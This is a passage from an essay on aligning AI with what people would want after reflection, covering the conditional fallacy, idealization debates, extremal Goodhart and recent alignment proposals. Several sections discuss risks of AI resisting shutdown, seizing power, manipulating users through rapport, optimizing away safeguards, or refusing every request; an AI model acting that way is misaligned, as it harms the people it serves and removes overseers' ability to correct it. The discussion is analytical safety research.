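Waiting itself might do very little harm. Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the potential value, so even three hundred years would lose less than a millionth. He worries more about destructive technologies that people would have to control long before then. When he wrote the post, he had in mind ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, but in the discussion he concedes that even this might not be realistic.

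Meanwhile, the AI has to act. Christiano and colleagues expect it to do "the basics", such as keeping people safe and fed, according to their present moral views. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals requires. This standard could also guide an AI while it waits. An AI that met it would stay honest even if it predicted that idealized people would approve of a well-meant deception. The conditional fallacy therefore couldn't lead it to lie, although the AI could still go wrong about anything the standard doesn't cover.

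An AI can be honest and competent and still not know whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Building the dam would prevent people from later choosing to keep the valley, but waiting might leave some of them short of water. The AI could ask people what they want now, but they might be as ill-informed as the person reaching for the bleach. It could predict what they would say after more thought, but that would again rely on a hypothetical, though a small one.

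Some recent work gives up on a final verdict. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, takes as its target the many goals people are pursuing at any given time. It expects these goals to evolve and doesn't assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. An AI with this target can start helping right away, but it will also influence how people's goals evolve, even if it doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. For example, if it teaches children while their parents deliberate, it will help shape the next generation of deliberators.

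## The disagreements that decide how much the objection matters

People can agree about the woman at the cinema and still disagree about whether AI designers should worry about cases like hers. Some think that what people would want on reflection can't be wrong, because it is what makes things good. Others accept that it can be wrong but expect the errors to be too rare to matter, or hope to give an AI a goal that isn't defined by a hypothetical.

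### Can the verdict be wrong?

In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks people's wishes make things good should consult wishes those people don't have. He compares idealizing a person to replacing a watch's weak battery, which makes sense if the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, even a slow watch would be right, and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate.

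Enoch thinks the same is true of wishes. The obvious reason to inform the person reaching for the bleach is that her informed wishes are better evidence of what is good for her. This reason assumes that some things are good or bad for her regardless of what she would wish. If wishes themselves make things good, informed wishes can't be more accurate than uninformed ones, because there is no independent fact for either to match.

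When a critic points to a bad verdict, the replies open to a defender of an idealized target depend on whether she believes in a standard of value beyond the verdict. If she does, she has an easy reason to idealize people, but she has to admit that the verdict can be wrong by that standard and find some way to limit the damage. If she thinks the verdict settles what is good, she needs another reason to idealize. She also can't reject an idealization just because she dislikes its results, since she would be judging them by a standard that she says doesn't exist.

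Many repairs to these theories began with a result that someone disliked. The squash player case, for instance, is a standard argument for asking the idealized person for advice. Enoch would call such a repair ad hoc if its only justification is that it gives the right answers. He grants for the sake of argument that idealizing theories give the right answers, but thinks people could invent many theories that do.

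The critic also has a problem if nothing beyond the idealized people's verdict makes things good or bad. She then can't object to the verdict just by calling it bad, and has to find a fault in how they reached it.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the view that a person's wishes make things good for her, and gives a reason for informing her that doesn't depend on this producing the right answers. A woman might want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, the marriage she wants isn't the one she would get, and information makes her wishes respond to the real one.

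Sobel compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. Testers can clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They can do all this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

Enoch also argues that people have a closer connection with their actual wishes than with those of an idealized self. Sobel replies that travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and the preferences they form from the answers don't seem alien to them. Enoch allows an exception for philosophers who want to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealization present their theories as revisions of that idea.

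If Sobel is right, both the defender and the critic can call some verdicts mistaken without appealing to an independent standard. In the riddle example, people who know the answer rate working it out at only 2. But the actual woman doesn't know the answer, so they have rated a different option from the one she has. This gives a defender a principled reason to adopt the advice form. The defender could also say that three hundred years of debate affects people's judgment of self-government much as toothpaste affects the taste of ice cream.

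An advisor may not always be able to understand an option accurately, though. Sobel himself once objected that nobody could compare all her possible first kisses, because after the first few she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody would. Accurate understanding also doesn't rule out the contemptuous advisor who recommends death. Someone who believes in a standard independent of the advisor's verdict can say this advice is wrong, but still has to explain how an AI could find that out. Someone who thinks the verdict settles the matter has to accept the advice or find another fault in the advisor.

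Donald Hubin's theory, which Sobel discusses, counts only what people actually want for its own sake, so it doesn't rely on hypothetical wishes. Information matters only because it helps people get what they already want. If a woman now wants the pleasure of discovery for its own sake, that wish counts even though she would lose it if she were informed. Enoch replies that Hubin also needs to explain why some actual wishes count and others don't. For a designer, the larger problem is that the theory leaves out anything people would come to value only through reflection.

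No experiment could show whether there is a standard beyond the verdict. But designers can find out what they believe by imagining that people who understood the options, and weren't tired or manipulated, reached a verdict the designers would hate. If the designers would still want to stop the AI from acting on it, they don't think the verdict settles what is good, and they should build an AI that people can stop.

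### Do rare errors matter?

Suppose an AI considers a million plans for a city and chooses the one that idealized people rate highest. Most of the plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the idealized people rate them correctly. But one plan in 10,000 would do serious harm and has a true value of −50. The idealized people rate each of these harmful plans at 120, perhaps because it removes protections they don't need.

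These ratings are wrong by 170 points for one plan in 10,000, so their average error is only 0.017 points per plan. An inspector who checked 100 plans at random would have a 99% chance of finding no errors.

But a million plans would include about 100 harmful ones, all rated above every ordinary plan. The chance that there are none is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44, so the AI is practically certain to choose a harmful plan. The risk depends on how many plans it considers:

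| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 86 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | −50 |

A short search helps a lot here, because an AI that considers 100 plans does almost twice as well as one that picks at random. But as the search gets longer, the gains from finding a better ordinary plan shrink, and the chance of including a harmful one keeps rising.

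Rare errors are dangerous when they put bad plans at the top of the ratings, so the example depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. If idealized people rated the harmful plans at 60, they would still be wrong by 110 points, but an AI that considered a million plans would choose an ordinary plan rated close to 100.

The conditional fallacy makes this more likely because idealized people overlook the same needs each time, rather than making mistakes at random. Suppose removing a protection, such as a cooling-off period, raises their rating of a plan by 1 and lowers its true value by 5. An AI searching for the highest rating would remove every protection it could. If it removed 30, the rating would rise by 30 and the true value would fall by 150.

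AI researchers call this general kind of failure "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains the argument in an essay from his series on otherness and control. Two ways of ranking options can agree about familiar cases but disagree about the far larger range of options that a powerful AI could search. If the two rankings are unrelated across that larger range, we should expect the top option on one to do no better on the other than an option picked at random.

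Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in this way. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single wonderful experience forever. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two rankings stop agreeing. In the city example, their disagreement is simply assumed in the rating of 120.

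Carlsmith also points out that the argument seems to apply to humans. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness possible, while negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. They agree about much in everyday life, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with happy beings and the other might eliminate all life. Even reading a book or falling in love can change a person's values slightly, so on the strictest version of the argument, nobody could trust their own future self. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and thinks we should question the assumptions behind it.

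If tiny differences in values were ruinous, CEV would be risky even without the conditional fallacy, because a slightly different period of reflection could change its result. If such differences usually aren't ruinous, CEV might still lead to a good future even if its result leaves out a few needs.

In a later essay, Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would produce a nearly worthless world, but he denies that we need to build an AI that optimizes this way. He would rather build one that follows instructions and refuses to do things like resist shutdown or take over the world. These refusals don't have to match human judgment in every imaginable case. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they are fooled by some pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

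Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that, in Yudkowsky's words, "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want" and accepts no correction. His argument is therefore a reason not to make CEV the final goal of a powerful AI, but it doesn't show that errors in CEV would be harmless. An AI that follows instructions could still predict what people would want on reflection, and leave them to decide what to do with the prediction.

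Carlsmith acknowledges that such an AI could be dangerous too. If it had any long-term goals of its own, it might find a harmful plan that its refusals didn't cover. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to take power. If we have to do this with early systems, he wants us to move quickly to a different arrangement.

Yudkowsky's defence of CEV as a starting process also relies on leaving room for improvement. In the city example, suppose people can notice and reverse a harmful plan, so that its true value is 40 instead of −50. An AI that considers a million plans still does a little worse than one that picks at random, but it no longer causes a disaster. However, idealized people might not think they need this protection, so the plans they overrate could include ones that remove it.

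Designers could learn more by checking the highest-rated plans than by checking random ones. In the original example, nearly all of the top 100 plans would be harmful. Researchers could try this on a small scale by having an AI search for the plans it predicts people would favour after reflection, then asking people to look for harm in the top few. They might not recognize the harm if a plan were complicated or unfamiliar.

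### Can a goal do without hypotheticals?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid extrapolating what people would want. In *Position*, competence is the AI's objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may pursue that objective. For example, patients may be more likely to continue a treatment if they are overconfident in it, so an AI that cared only about health would learn to exaggerate. The honesty constraint forbids this even if the patients would approve on reflection. The rule itself contains no hypothetical, and auditors can check whether an AI follows it by comparing the confidence the AI expresses with its internal probabilities.

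But an AI could satisfy all three constraints by refusing every request, so it also needs an objective. The paper recommends, among other things, training AI systems to learn what people "would prefer given accurate information about consequences", which is another hypothetical. If the accurate information includes the answer to the riddle, the AI may again conclude that it should tell everyone. This hypothetical changes people much less than three hundred years of debate would, but it has the same form.

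*Position* also uses a hypothetical to justify its constraints, which it describes as reflecting "the AI they would actually want to encounter". This is less of a problem, because the AI can follow the constraints without working out what people would want. If the designers were wrong about that, they would have a weaker reason for the rule against lying, but the AI would still follow it.

*Position* also discusses asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. An actual person then considers a hypothetical situation, so nobody has to predict a hypothetical person's wishes. The person reaching for the bleach can say now that she wouldn't want to drink it if it weren't water. The paper considers this an improvement, but only a partial one, because people's existing opinions can distort their answers.

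*Full-Stack Alignment* recommends "thick models of value", which represent people's values together with the reasons for them and their social meaning. A simple ranking shows only that a woman prefers solving a riddle to being told the answer. A thick model could also record that she values discovery, which requires her not to know the answer yet. The AI could then leave her to solve the riddle without having to ask what an informed version of her would want.

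One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, instead of relying on labels like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The interviews are with actual people, although most have to imagine being in the situation.

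*Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes theories that correct people's preferences by supposing they had full information, because someone has to make a value judgment about what counts as full information. But its own proposal requires a similar judgment to distinguish drift and manipulation from changes in values that people "would endorse upon reflection and with further deliberation". The citizens worn out by centuries of debate might well endorse their loss of interest in governing themselves.

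This hypothetical affects only which changes the AI accepts, not the values it starts with. The paper's other test requires a new value to improve on the old one. That test doesn't refer to what anyone would endorse, but designers still have to decide what counts as an improvement.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values will become outdated, partly because AI changes the world that people had in mind when they wrote it. It also argues that a fixed procedure for finding values has the same weakness. Designers have to choose the procedure, and it might give different results in a world that AI has transformed. This objection applies more clearly to Christiano's formalization than to CEV, which can replace itself.

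Spizzirri instead proposes an "open specification", in which an AI keeps revising its values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, through its dealings with people. To show how concepts can become outdated, he imagines an assistant that has built emotional rapport with its users. They agree to things "they would never have approved absent the relationship", and he suggests that this consent may result from manipulation.

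But as a general test of manipulation, this would commit the conditional fallacy. A patient might agree to an operation by a doctor she has known for twenty years but refuse it from a stranger. If we imagine her without that relationship, we also remove her good reason to trust the doctor. The test would count well-earned trust as manipulation.

An AI with an open specification needs some test of this kind, because otherwise it could teach people to love pebbles and then revise its own values to match. Spizzirri admits that people could manipulate the process and that it could settle on bad goals. He thinks observers could notice and correct such problems, as adults can when a child's moral development goes wrong. But adults rely on some idea of what healthy development looks like, and the people monitoring an AI would need one too. Spizzirri acknowledges that their monitoring could also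 become fixed and outdated.

*Positive Alignment* relies less on hypotheticals. It proposes that people authorize an AI to help them act on their higher-order goals. Someone who wants to stop smoking could ask the AI to discourage her when she wants a cigarette. She already has both wishes, so the AI doesn't need to ask what an improved version of her would want. But the paper also rejects satisfying preferences "regardless of whether they are appropriate or not", and an AI that had to judge which ones were appropriate might use a hypothetical to do so.

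A goal without hypotheticals is harder to defend in emergencies. If the person reaching for the bleach is in the room, the AI can tell her what is in the glass, and then she is actually informed. A doctor can't inform an unconscious patient, and usually has to consider what the patient would want for her unconscious self. A fixed rule such as "always keep the patient alive" avoids the hypothetical, but it would be wrong for a patient who would have refused the treatment. Anyone who wants to avoid hypotheticals entirely has to say what an AI should do in cases like this.

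### What experiments could measure

How much the objection matters also depends on how much deliberation changes people and whether those changes are side effects. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 measures how different ways of deliberating change people's verdicts, or how accurately language models predict considered judgments, so the size of the problem is still mostly guesswork.

Researchers could start by randomly assigning people to discuss a question for an afternoon or for a month. They could vary the order of the arguments, for the same reason that Sobel's testers vary the order of the flavours. Afterwards, they could ask participants what they want for themselves and what they would recommend for people who hadn't taken part, then repeat the questions after a few weeks' rest.

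Suppose 60% of the people in the month-long discussion want an AI to take over local decisions, compared with 35% of those who talked for an afternoon. If the 60% fell to 40% after a rest, most of the difference would have been temporary, perhaps because of tiredness. The remaining 5 points could reflect something people had learned or a more lasting side effect, and the experiment wouldn't show which. But if the tired participants wanted to hand over their own decisions but still advised others to keep theirs, that would be good evidence for the advice form.

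A language model could predict each participant's answers before the discussion began. Accurate predictions would show that an AI can work out the verdict, at least for short discussions, but not that the verdict is right. Some groups should also deliberate without a language model. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell people's own preferences from suggestions they have accepted.

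A month is very short compared with the centuries of deliberation in some proposals, so finding little change wouldn't be very reassuring. A large change would be more informative, because designers would then know that even a month of deliberation can alter the wishes they are trying to discover.
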